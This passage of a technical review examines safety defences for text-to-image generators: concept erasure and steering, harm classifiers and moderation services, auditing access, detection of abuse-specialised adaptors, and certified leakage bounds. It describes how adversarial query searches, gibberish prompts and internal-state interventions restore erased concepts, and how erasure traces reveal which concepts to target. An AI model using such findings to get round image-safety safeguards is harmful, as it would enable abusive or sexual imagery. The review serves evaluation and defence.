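But a fixed direction can cover more than we would expect from this argument. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between a language model's representations of 1,000 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, mapped the result into an image generator's embedding space and added it to every prompt. On Flux1-Schnell, this reduced the share of harmful images across all of I2P from 30.7% to 3.8%. CLIPScore fell from 31.9 to 30.8, and FID rose from 29.2 to 34.4.

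The projection example shows one reason this method might do less damage. Adding (0, −3) to (3, 4) and (4, 3) gives (3, 1) and (4, 0), which still point in different directions. Addition shifts all the embeddings by the same amount, so it preserves the differences along the unsafe direction that projection removes.

The results were less impressive on other generators. On Z-Image-Turbo, the share of harmful images fell from 30.4% to 0.2%, but FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5. A random direction also reduced the share to 17.1%, so some of the reduction probably came from degrading the images. When Poppi and colleagues knew which category applied, separate directions for each category worked better than a single one. They measured usefulness on ordinary captions, so it's unknown how their single direction affects safety-adjacent prompts.

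Nonlinear methods are another way around the problem. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, built the collection of prompt pairs that Poppi and colleagues used. They also found that linear steering often degrades images for harmless prompts. To show why, they created artificial data in which the harmful points form a horizontal oval and the harmless ones a vertical oval around the same centre. The two averages are the same, so steering along the difference between them does nothing. A small neural network could still learn to map one shape onto the other. Their defence uses such a network inside the generator and activates it only when the internal state resembles known harmful examples. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) also uses a small network to reshape the text embeddings, and leaves the encoder unchanged.

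Defences that retrain the encoder, such as the one in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), can also give each harmful prompt its own correction. SAGE kept nearly all of the original TIFA score while suppressing nudity, which shows that a trained encoder can be effective and fairly selective for at least one kind of harm. Park and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule out a broader defence of this kind.

It also doesn't apply to defences that use finished pictures. An image checker doesn't change the embeddings, so it can't merge two meanings, although it can still refuse a harmless picture. DiSCO rewrites a prompt when a detector flags the resulting picture. It used the same labelled reference pictures for all seven I2P categories, and Zhang and colleagues found that harm fell in every category. A shared safety signal can therefore work across categories if the system uses it to search for a different correction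 for each prompt.

The trade-off is a pattern that Park and colleagues observed in three text encoders, not a mathematical law. It is a good reason not to rely on one large unsafe subspace, but it doesn't show that every broad defence must be unselective. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies theoretically how much information a representation can keep when a concept is completely erased.

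### Do anchor pairs bring back the closed list?

The exact wording of CALM's anchor pairs doesn't seem to matter much. With only a quarter of the pairs, the ASR on 30 attack prompts was 8.9%, compared with 10.0% for the full bank. Park and colleagues also had Gemini and Qwen3-8B write new banks. On MMA-Diffusion, these gave ASRs of 12.2% and 21.3%, close to the 18.2% for ChatGPT's bank.

However, all these banks cover the same seven categories, and every bank has a category relevant to the nudity attacks used in the main tests. The researchers left out a category when they tested pooled subspaces but didn't do the same for CALM. A direct test would be to remove all the sexual pairs and check whether the other six categories still suppress nudity. The ViSU results suggest that CALM can handle tags that aren't on its list, but many of these 20 tags probably overlap with its seven categories.

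The list also determines which harmless subjects are at risk. ChatGPT listed "warfare", "autopsy" and "depression" as harmful, and paired them with "strategy game", "medical study" and "low mood". Because CALM averages the pairs in each category, it wouldn't directly replace warfare with a strategy game. But it could still weaken the subject of pictures made by a war historian or a mental-health charity.

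Functional visual harm is an even harder case. The bank contains "fraud" and "forgery", but a request for a picture of a healed scar needn't include either word, so CALM might well leave it unchanged. A harmful combination of two harmless things could be missed in the same way. A developer can easily add more pairs, but only after someone has recognised the harm and found words for it.

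## Can harm be detected without access to the model's internals?

Outsiders such as customers, journalists and regulators are often the first to notice a new harm, though they see only prompts and pictures. To judge a single picture, they need only the picture and a standard. Judging what a model can produce is much harder, because no set of pictures shows everything the model could generate.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

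Q16 and NudeNet, the usual judges in tests of defences, both learned from real photographs. As Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, explain, Q16 uses CLIP to turn an image into a vector $v$, then compares it with two learned text embeddings, $t^{+}$ for morally acceptable content and $t^{-}$ for unacceptable content. It flags the image if

$$\cos(v,t^{-})>\cos(v,t^{+})$$

NudeNet is an ordinary image-recognition network that its developers trained from scratch on labelled pictures. Neither classifier can detect a new category without more training.

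UnsafeBench tests five classifiers of this kind and three general models that can interpret images. Qu and colleagues took 11 harm categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. They used 158 keywords to search for real images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection from the web, and for generated images on Lexica, an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images. After they removed the unclear ones, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

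The benchmark's score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged images that are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful images that the classifier flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Classifier | Category | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
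| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16 | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4V | Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

NudeNet and the safety checker did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. This suggests that training images affect performance. But the gap is not uniform, since Q16 did much better on generated images in the "shocking" category. F1 also tends to rise with the share of harmful images in a test set, which may explain some of the differences.

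Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated images the classifiers got wrong were paintings or grids of several small pictures. To test whether this mattered, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings or had more tiles. Recognition generally got worse as the changes got stronger. However, the final test used only 17 original photographs, and because the classifiers had recognised all of them, the results could not have improved.

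Errors like these also distort the attack success rates in earlier studies. If a defended model really produces harmful images at rate $a$, and the judge has recall $R$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless images, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured ASR}=R\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

In UnsafeBench's hate category, Q16 detected 69.4% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag about 22% of images from a defence that left 10% harmful, and 16.6% from a defence that left none. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two defences would therefore appear as about five. The safe images in this category came from searches for hateful content, so Q16 probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary pictures.

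GPT-4V was the best classifier overall, but its F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the researchers worded the question. It did worst when they only asked it to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and adding definitions of the harms helped.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Newer classifiers make the definition part of the input. LlavaGuard, from 2024, is an early example built on an open model that interprets images. Google followed with a classifier of four billion parameters, which its ShieldGemma Team describes in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). It receives an image, a written rule such as "The image shall not contain content that depicts explicit or graphic sexual acts", and the question of whether the image violates it. *Shieldstral* is smaller still, with three billion parameters, and answers any yes-or-no question about an image or a text. According to *Shieldstral* (2026),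 it uses the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" to compute

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

and flags the content if $s$ is at least 0.5. If "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 0.2, then $s$ is 0.73, so the classifier flags the picture. A service that set its threshold at 0.8 would let it through. ShieldGemma 2 uses nearly the same formula.

A classifier that adapts to different policies could let a medical publisher permit surgical photographs and a children's site forbid them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) demonstrates a guardrail that allows a sexual image when the policy permits sexual content, while still blocking other kinds of harm.

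It is less clear how well these models follow a policy they haven't been trained on. Shieldstral's training pairs the same content with a question that fits it and a question about a neighbouring category, so the model has to learn to distinguish categories as well as recognise danger in general. It reached an F1 of 91.3% on a new set of fine-grained categories, but the examples in that test were all text. For images, its training questions came from only 14 subcategories, and its average F1 on existing benchmarks that include images was 83.8%.

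Google's ShieldGemma 2 was trained on three policies, covering sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. On Google's own test images for violence, it had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. LlavaGuard, given the same policy, found every violent image, but its precision was only 40%. ShieldGemma 2 had an advantage because similar pipelines produced its training and test images. Its F1 for sexual content was 89% on Google's test set and 64% on UnsafeBench.

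Google first had to relabel the UnsafeBench images under its own policies, and many that Qu and colleagues had labeled unsafe now counted as safe. So few violent and dangerous images remained that the team mainly reported false alarms for those two categories. A classifier's score can therefore change a good deal with the policy, even on the same images.

The ShieldGemma Team also says that its model isn't designed for images whose harm comes from the combination of a picture and its text. This may explain part of the model's poor result on FVH-Bench, where harmful images often imitate documents or messages. Zhu and colleagues gave the model the same written policy as Shieldstral, which did much better.

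Cost and speed also affect which classifier a service can use. *SafeVision* (2025) argues that large general models are too slow and expensive to screen every image on a big platform, while small ones often do worse than traditional classifiers. In 2024, Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V to classify 1,000 images. Prices have changed since then, but the cost per image still matters to a service with millions of images.

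### How well do moderation services match human judgement?

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three moderation systems with human ratings. The 1,500 images came from five open generators with the external safety filters switched off. A sixth were generated from ordinary news captions and the rest from prompts that asked for one of five kinds of harm. Eight people rated the images on a scale from no harm to extreme harm, and each image received at least four ratings.

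The raters found violence in 89% of the images that were meant to be gory. The intended harm appeared in 48% of the images for sexual content, 46% for hate, 44% for stereotypes and 34% for self-harm. More than 96% of the images from ordinary captions were safe in every category. Agreement was high for sexual content and violence (a kappa of about 0.85) and lower for hate and stereotypes (closer to 0.6).

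The table gives precision and recall in per cent, followed by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful image gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Harm | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2 / 30.4 / 0.92 | 64.7 / 70.7 / 0.83 | 10.0 / 20.1 / 0.50 |
| Violence | 93.4 / 68.6 / 0.94 | 93.7 / 63.4 / 0.81 | 59.3 / 37.2 / 0.79 |
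| Self-harm | 93.3 / 14.9 / 0.95 | 17.5 / 64.9 / 0.71 | 9.4 / 58.5 / 0.68 |
| Hate | 3.5 / 4.3 / 0.49 | 100 / 6.8 / 0.53 | 22.4 / 56.0 / 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2 / 8.2 / 0.47 | 0 / 0 / 0.49 | 9.9 / 31.7 / 0.46 |

OpenAI's service missed 85% of the self-harm images, but its AUC for them was 0.95, which means it ranked the images well but used a threshold that was too high for this purpose. Lowering the threshold would catch many more of them but also cause more false alarms. For stereotypes, all three systems ranked the images no better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

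The results for hate and stereotypes are partly unfair to the systems. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no specific category for either, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each system's highest score for any kind of harm. A gory picture that rightly scored high for violence therefore counted as a false alarm in the test for hate. The figures show that these systems can't pick out hateful images, but the systems might still block some of them. ShieldGemma's result for sexual content is so far below Google's own figures that there may also have been a problem with the set-up.

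The researchers counted even mild content as harmful, which probably lowered recall because mild cases are easier to miss. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, which matters most for hate and stereotypes. Some of the "correct" answers would change with different raters.

The same study also tested detectors of synthetic images. Such a detector might help an insurer with the fake photograph of a healed scar, which no harm classifier would flag. The detector SPAI gave safe generated images an average score of 88% and extreme ones 80%. A version trained on additional pictures from social media, including explicit ones, gave safe images 81% and extreme ones 97%. Every picture in this test was synthetic, so a detector that had simply learned to treat explicit pictures as fake would also have scored higher on the extreme ones. Such a detector would wrongly label real photographs of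 abuse or war as fake.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 images, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its detector has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful images and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 images. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct:

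$$P=\frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}=\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

where $\pi$ is the share of images that are harmful.

For this reason, precision in a test is a poor predictor of precision on a live service. OpenAI's 98.2% for sexual content comes from a sample in which roughly one image in eight was sexual. The published figures imply about one false alarm among roughly 1,300 non-sexual images. If only one image in a thousand were sexual, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm.

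For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 3,150 harmless images, even if it raised no false alarms. FVH-Bench contains only 200 harmless images.

A service could send the flagged images to a second detector. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 903 harmful images and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 90%. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because if one wrongly flags a painting of a battle as gore, another may well do the same.

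The precision a service needs depends on what it does with an alarm. Many services might accept withholding 9,990 harmless pictures in a million, since users can try again, but reporting 9,990 innocent users to the police would be indefensible.

### What an interface hides

An outsider can also try to judge the generator itself by sending it prompts and examining the images. A single harmful image proves that the service can produce one. With enough prompts of a given kind, the outsider can estimate how often they lead to harmful images, and even bound the probability. But these results apply to the whole service, which may include a prompt filter, a prompt rewriter and an image checker as well as the generator.

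The probability that a user sees a harmful picture is roughly

$$P(\text{shown})=P(\text{made})\times P(\text{missed by the filters}\mid\text{made})$$

In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, these two factors were 22% and 3.9%, whose product is 0.9%. An outsider who measured 0.9% couldn't distinguish this system from one whose generator made harmful images only 0.9% of the time and had no filters. The two systems would behave very differently if a filter failed or if someone obtained the weights.

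Refusals are just as ambiguous. If a request for a boxing match is refused, a filter may have blocked the prompt, or the generator may have drawn a bloody image that a checker withheld. A company can also change the model or a filter without notice. An outsider who repeats the same prompts a month later may get a different result and be unable to tell whether the generator improved, a filter became stricter or the random seeds happened to produce less harmful images. Fuchi and Takagi's black-box test of erasure also needs the original model for comparison.

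According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), trying to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of intent and even if the attempt fails. Auditors there therefore can't legally test whether a generator will produce such material by prompting it to do so.

### Screening a model without generating pictures

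Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for another way to test models for this kind of harm. They studied LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise an open generator in a particular subject or style. People share them on platforms such as CivitAI, where users train hundreds of thousands of new ones in a month. Some offenders make adaptors to generate abuse material. The US clearing house for reports of abuse material received 67,000 about AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

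Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into the generator with the adaptor installed, without a prompt. It records the activations (the numbers inside the network) at chosen layers during denoising, and stops before the decoder would turn anything into a picture. For adaptor $\Delta$, it averages the activations $H^{(t)}$ over $T$ steps and $m$ samples of noise $\nu_j$:

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

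A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which averages belong to harmful adaptors. The idea is that training on a certain kind of picture shifts the generator's internal responses even when it is given no prompt.

To check what the classifier was learning, the researchers trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. A simpler method, which classified the adaptors' raw weights, could often tell two ordinary datasets apart, so it was evidently picking up quirks of the data as well as the content. For two of the three generators, Gaussian probing was good at separating ordinary datasets from adult ones but near chance at separating datasets of the same kind. When the researchers altered superficial properties of the adaptor files without changing how the adaptors behaved, the AUC for raw weights fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the AUC for probing stayed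 above 0.92.

In the main test, the classifier had to distinguish abuse-specialised adaptors from about 1,000 others collected on CivitAI. It identified all 18 abuse-specialised adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1. Authorised organisations kept custody of these adaptors, and the researchers neither held nor generated any abuse material.

These samples are small. With no misses among 18 adaptors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). For 34 and 74 adaptors, the upper limits are about 8% and 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

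The classifier wrongly flagged less than 1% of the ordinary adaptors for the two Stable Diffusion models. For FLUX.1, the paper's text gives error rates of 4.2% for ordinary adaptors and 1.9% for adult ones, but a figure caption gives 2–4% for the adult ones. Some of the flagged adult adaptors may actually have been trained on abuse material. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless uploads, so a person would still need to investigate before anyone was accused.

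The method doesn't require generating images, but it does require white-box access to both the generator and the adaptor. A platform that hosts the files has this access, while a customer of a closed service does not. The method also covers only adaptors trained directly on abuse material, not harm that arises when users combine several adaptors. Nobody has yet shown that it can assess an original model with no adaptor.

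### What can remain after erasure

White-box access also allows a more demanding test of concept erasure. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that pass the ordinary test, in which the original model draws a cat when asked and the edited one doesn't. SAE-Audit then checks whether a small intervention inside the edited model can make it draw a cat again, without changing its weights or the prompt.

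The audit relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues train it only on the original model. They compare how the original and edited models respond to pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether a street contains a cat or a dog. Features that respond strongly to the cat in the original model but weakly in the edited one are candidates for what the erasure suppressed. They then give the edited model a fixed signal based on the original's response, and test it on scenes they hadn't used to build the signal. As a control, they repeat the procedure with random features.

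They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for the audit. Without any intervention, the edited models' average detection rate for the erased concept was 0.00. They counted a concept as having returned if the intervention raised its detection rate at least 20 percentage points above the rate with random features. This happened in 40 of the 67 cases, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted material. For nudity, the detector was positive in 48% to 77% of test images, compared with at most 6% for the control.

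The total of 40 somewhat overstates the audit's success. It counts a case if either of two versions of the audit succeeded, and the versions individually succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. Results on the test images also influenced some of the design. In a fresh test with settings fixed in advance, a cat returned in 7 of 48 images from a model edited with UCE and in none for the control, a difference smaller than the 20-point margin. A pilot on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, too small a difference to mean much.

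The detectors sometimes accepted fragments, such as a patch of cat fur with no cat. In a sample that three people checked, 10 of 20 pictures contained both a recognisable cat and the scene from the prompt, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

The audit can't establish that the edited models retained the concept, because the signal comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. The signal can even produce the concept when the prompt asks for something else. The edited model may have kept the concept but lost access to it, or it may have rebuilt the concept from the signal. The response was specific to the concept, with an average detection rate of 40% when the signal was for the right concept and 4% when it was for the wrong one. A failed audit doesn't prove that the concept was removed either, since another intervention might succeed.

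SAE-Audit does show that a model can pass an ordinary output test and still respond readily to a signal for the concept that was meant to be removed. This matters more for a downloadable model than for a hosted service, whose users can't alter its internal states.

### Erasure leaves traces

A developer might want to keep the list of erased concepts secret, especially if it contains the names of people who asked for protection. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with both the original and edited weights can often work out which concepts the developer erased and how many. The analysis takes seconds and doesn't require generating any images.

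On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detection method identified the exact set of erased objects in every test for most of the 12 erasure methods. When ESD had erased five objects at once, it identified the exact set in 94% of tests. These tests mostly used everyday objects, and the detection method can find a concept only if it appears in the vocabulary being searched.

An auditor could use the same kind of analysis to check a developer's claim about what it erased. But an attacker could also use it to learn which concepts to try to restore, and a list of people the developer meant to protect could become public. Finding traces of an edit doesn't show that the edit worked, so an auditor would still have to test the model's behaviour.

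### Which claims need internal access?

The necessary access depends on exactly what a company or its critics claim.

| Claim | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| This picture violates a certain policy | The picture and the policy |
| The service showed harmful pictures in a certain share of test requests | Prompts and final pictures |
| The generator seldom makes harmful pictures, even without its filters | Pictures from before the filters, or the weights |
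| The filters catch most of what the generator gets wrong | Pictures from before and after the filters |
| This adaptor specialises in child abuse material | Weights of the generator and the adaptor, and a classifier trained on lawfully held examples |
| An erased concept stays suppressed when someone alters the model's internal states | Weights of the edited model and, for SAE-Audit, the original |
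| The developer erased the concepts it says it erased | Weights of both models |

Checking the third and fourth claims doesn't require the model's weights. The company could give an auditor a version of the service with the filters switched off, or save the pictures blocked during a test for the auditor to examine. OpenAI's system card reports counts from before and after filtering, but outsiders have to trust the company's prompts and labels. An auditor with access to the unfiltered pictures could check both.

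## Can a defence come with a guarantee?

An attack success rate (ASR) can't guarantee anything, because it depends on how long the tester searches for attacks. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, each with a different defence against sexual content. The defences were ESD, UCE and TraSCE, which steers generation without changing the weights. The researchers used three attack methods and repeated each test five times.

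| Defence | ASR with 100 queries (%) | ASR with 10,000 queries (%) | Highest run with 10,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| UCE | 0 | 65 | 80 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 60 | 80 |

A tester who stopped at 100 queries would have given all three a perfect score. All three rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so the curves don't show how high they would go.

Some of this rise is expected if a search counts as successful once any query works. Suppose each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the concept. A search then succeeds 1% of the time with 100 queries, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000 (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Real attacks use the results of earlier queries, so they may not follow this curve.

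### What a clean test proves

Random sampling does support a guarantee of a limited kind. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently from a fixed source, generates one image from each, and finds no harmful image. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the true rate $\mu$ can lie above the measured rate $\hat\mu$ after $n$ draws:

$$\Pr(\mu-\hat\mu\ge\epsilon)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

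For 95% confidence, the right side should equal 0.05. Solving for the margin gives

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.039$$

The measured rate is zero, so by Hoeffding's bound the true rate is at most 3.9%. A calculation designed for yes-or-no results gives a much lower limit. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 1,000 clean images is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 0.05 when $p$ is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives approximately the same limit. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it uses the same margin for every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

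A failure rate of 0.3% could still mean 3,000 harmful images in a million requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need to check about three million images and find no failures.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) used counts of this kind, each from 1,500 images, to measure how often defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produce an erased concept. After RECE erased golf balls, the model produced none, which puts the upper limit on leakage at about 0.2%. For nudity, the measured leakage was 1.4% with RECE (95% interval 0.9% to 2.1%), 9.8% with ESD, 16.4% with UCE and 85.5% with SLD.

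These intervals are narrow, but the nudity test used just four explicit prompts. SLD's rate was 85.5% on that test and 14.1% on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, which are less explicit. Both figures can be right because they describe different prompts. A service would want a bound for future requests, but it can't draw a random sample of requests it hasn't received yet.

The detector's mistakes also affect the counts. Zhu recalculated the rates for a detector that catches 90% to 98% of nude images and correctly passes 95% to 99% of the others. UCE's 16.4% became a range from 12.3% to 17.3%, and RECE's 1.4% became a range from zero to 0.45%. False alarms could therefore account for all of RECE's apparent leaks.

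### Certifying a neighbourhood

Mansi and colleagues try to get beyond a fixed set of prompts. Their certificate covers a neighbourhood of embeddings, including many that match no prompt anyone has written. If $x_c$ is the embedding of a prompt that names the concept $c$, the neighbourhood is

$$S_r(c)=\{x_c+U_c\,a:\ \lVert a\rVert\le r\}$$

The columns of $U_c$ are directions in which the concept gets stronger or weaker, $a$ sets how far to move along each, and $r$ is the furthest allowed distance. The residual leakage $p^*$ is the probability that the defended model draws the concept, given an embedding picked at random from this neighbourhood and fresh random noise.

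Nobody can compute $p^*$ exactly. The neighbourhood contains infinitely many embeddings, and there is no perfect judge of the images. The researchers therefore settle for what they call approximate certification. From a finite sample, the tester has to find a bound $\hat B$ such that

$$\Pr\bigl(p^*\le \hat B+\epsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an allowance for error and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With $\delta=0.01$, the confidence is 99%.

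The test uses a steering unit to move a prompt's embedding along the concept's direction. A text classifier then checks whether the new embedding still contains the concept. If it does, the defended model generates an image from the embedding, and an image classifier checks whether the image shows the concept.

The classifiers' errors enter the bound by a simple argument. If a classifier gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, the rate it reports can't differ from the true rate by more than five percentage points. With $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ for the measured error rates of the two classifiers, the result is

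$$p^*\le \hat p_{\text{steer}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+m$$

where $\hat p_{\text{steer}}$ is the share of embeddings that the text classifier rejects, $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of pictures in which the image classifier finds the concept, and $m$ is a margin for sampling error. The first term is there out of caution. When steering fails, the test draws no picture, so the proof treats every such case as a leak.

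Mansi and colleagues worked the formula through for violence in SDXL-Turbo without any defence:

$$0.268+0.158+0.134+0.137+0.040=0.737$$

The model therefore draws violence at most 73.7% of the time, with 99% confidence. Only 15.8 of those percentage points come from pictures in which the classifier found violence. The other 57.9 come from failed steering, classifier errors and sampling margins, so most of the bound reflects the weakness of the test rather than the generator's behaviour.

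The sampling margins are small because the samples are large, with about 138,000 embeddings for each text measurement and 12,000 pictures for each image measurement. Under Hoeffding's inequality, halving a margin takes four times as many samples. More samples would not reduce the classifier errors.

### Bounds for six erasure methods

The researchers certified six methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, three of which this report has not yet described. CA fine-tunes the model, SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to the concept, and CoGFD was designed to erase combinations of concepts. Each cell in the table gives the ASR of the strongest attack, then the certified bound, both in per cent. The figures are averages over ten artistic styles, three kinds of harmful content (hate, sexual content and violence) or ten celebrities.

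| Model and method | Styles | Harmful content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, CA | 38.4 → 39.5 | 27.9 → 28.9 | 6.9 → 10.5 |
| SD-Turbo, ESD | 60.0 → 63.7 | 19.4 → 20.8 | 40.0 → 55.2 |
| SD-Turbo, MACE | 50.2 → 42.7 | 25.0 → 21.9 | 15.0 → 53.6 |
| SD-Turbo, SSD | 38.3 → 54.6 | 46.7 → 71.1 | 13.3 → 65.2 |
| SD-Turbo, UCE | 2.5 → 5.1 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 3.4 → 5.3 |
| SD-Turbo, CoGFD | 5.4 → 8.2 | 18.9 → 19.5 | 8.6 → 9.5 |
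| SDXL-Turbo, CA | 23.1 → 29.9 | 15.7 → 16.8 | 16.7 → 31.9 |
| SDXL-Turbo, ESD | 11.4 → 28.2 | 20.1 → 54.6 | 10.8 → 54.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo, MACE | 10.8 → 50.1 | 36.9 → 32.5 | 11.2 → 21.3 |
| SDXL-Turbo, SSD | 43.9 → 46.6 | 42.7 → 69.9 | 25.2 → 54.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo, UCE | 20.4 → 25.9 | 30.8 → 30.9 | 31.2 → 50.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo, CoGFD | 15.3 → 15.1 | 46.6 → 48.0 | 25.5 → 31.7 |

Mansi and colleagues report that the bounds exceed attack success rates by 16.2% on average. The published figures show that this is a difference in percentage points, averaged over all attacks. When only the strongest attack in each case is counted, the average gap is 11.4 points.

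The paper treats this gap as leakage that the attacks missed, but an upper bound only limits how high leakage can be. A useless bound of 100% would make the gap even larger. For SSD and celebrities on SD-Turbo, the strongest attack succeeded 13.3% of the time and the bound is 65.2%, but the true figure could be anywhere below the bound. Evidence of hidden leakage would have to come from a lower bound or from the pictures themselves.

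For harmful content, the lowest of the twelve bounds is 16.8%. That is far too high to reassure anyone running a public service, though the bounds may still help a developer see which method needs more work.

### How far the certificate reaches

In four of the 36 cases, the attack success rate exceeded the certified bound. For MACE and artistic styles on SD-Turbo, the rate was 50.2% and the bound 42.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits an average over a chosen distribution of embeddings. Suppose 1% of a neighbourhood always produces the concept and the rest never does. The average leakage is 1%, but an attacker who finds that 1% succeeds every time.

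Mansi and colleagues note that the winning prompts in such cases were mostly gibberish, and call them unrealistic. Ordinary users would be unlikely to type them, but the paper presents the certificate as a bound under adversarial prompting, and an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

The neighbourhood is also much smaller than the formula suggests. In the experiments, $U_c$ is a single direction, and the researchers moved along it from each of 600 prompts per concept. The certified region for each concept is therefore 600 short line segments in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers sampled distances near the point where the text classifier's label changes, so many of the embeddings were borderline cases. A user who types the concept's name may start from an embedding where the concept is much stronger.

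Reusing the 600 prompts also limits what the margin of error covers. The researchers correctly argue that Hoeffding's inequality needs independent trials but not a different prompt for each one. They drew about 230 random distances per prompt to get 138,000 embeddings. But the resulting margin of 0.5 points for the steering rate applies only to the average over those 600 prompts. For new prompts from the same source, only 600 draws are independent, and the same inequality gives a margin of 7.6 points.

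The proof also assumes that the classifiers' measured error rates still hold on the embeddings and pictures being certified. That is a strong assumption for an edited model, which may produce pictures unlike those used to check the classifiers. For instance, detectors in the SAE-Audit study accepted a patch of fur as a cat.

Some of the lowest bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. For SD-Turbo, the paper reports average classifier errors of 5.8% for text and 6.9% for images. With the 4-point sampling margin, these add up to 16.7 points even if the model leaks nothing. Yet five of the 18 SD-Turbo bounds are below that, the lowest at 5.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The classifiers may have been far more accurate for some concepts than on average, or the table may leave out part of the allowance, in which case those figures aren't valid bounds.

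### Certified removal of data

Another kind of certificate covers the removal of training data. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company may want to show that its model no longer depends on someone's photographs. It could retrain the model without them, but that is very expensive. Certified data removal instead adjusts the existing model and bounds how far the result differs from a retrained one.

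Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, use a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. Let $W$ be the adjusted model's weights and $W'$ the weights from retraining without the data and then applying the same randomised procedure. For every set $T$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr(W\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(W'\in T)+\delta$$

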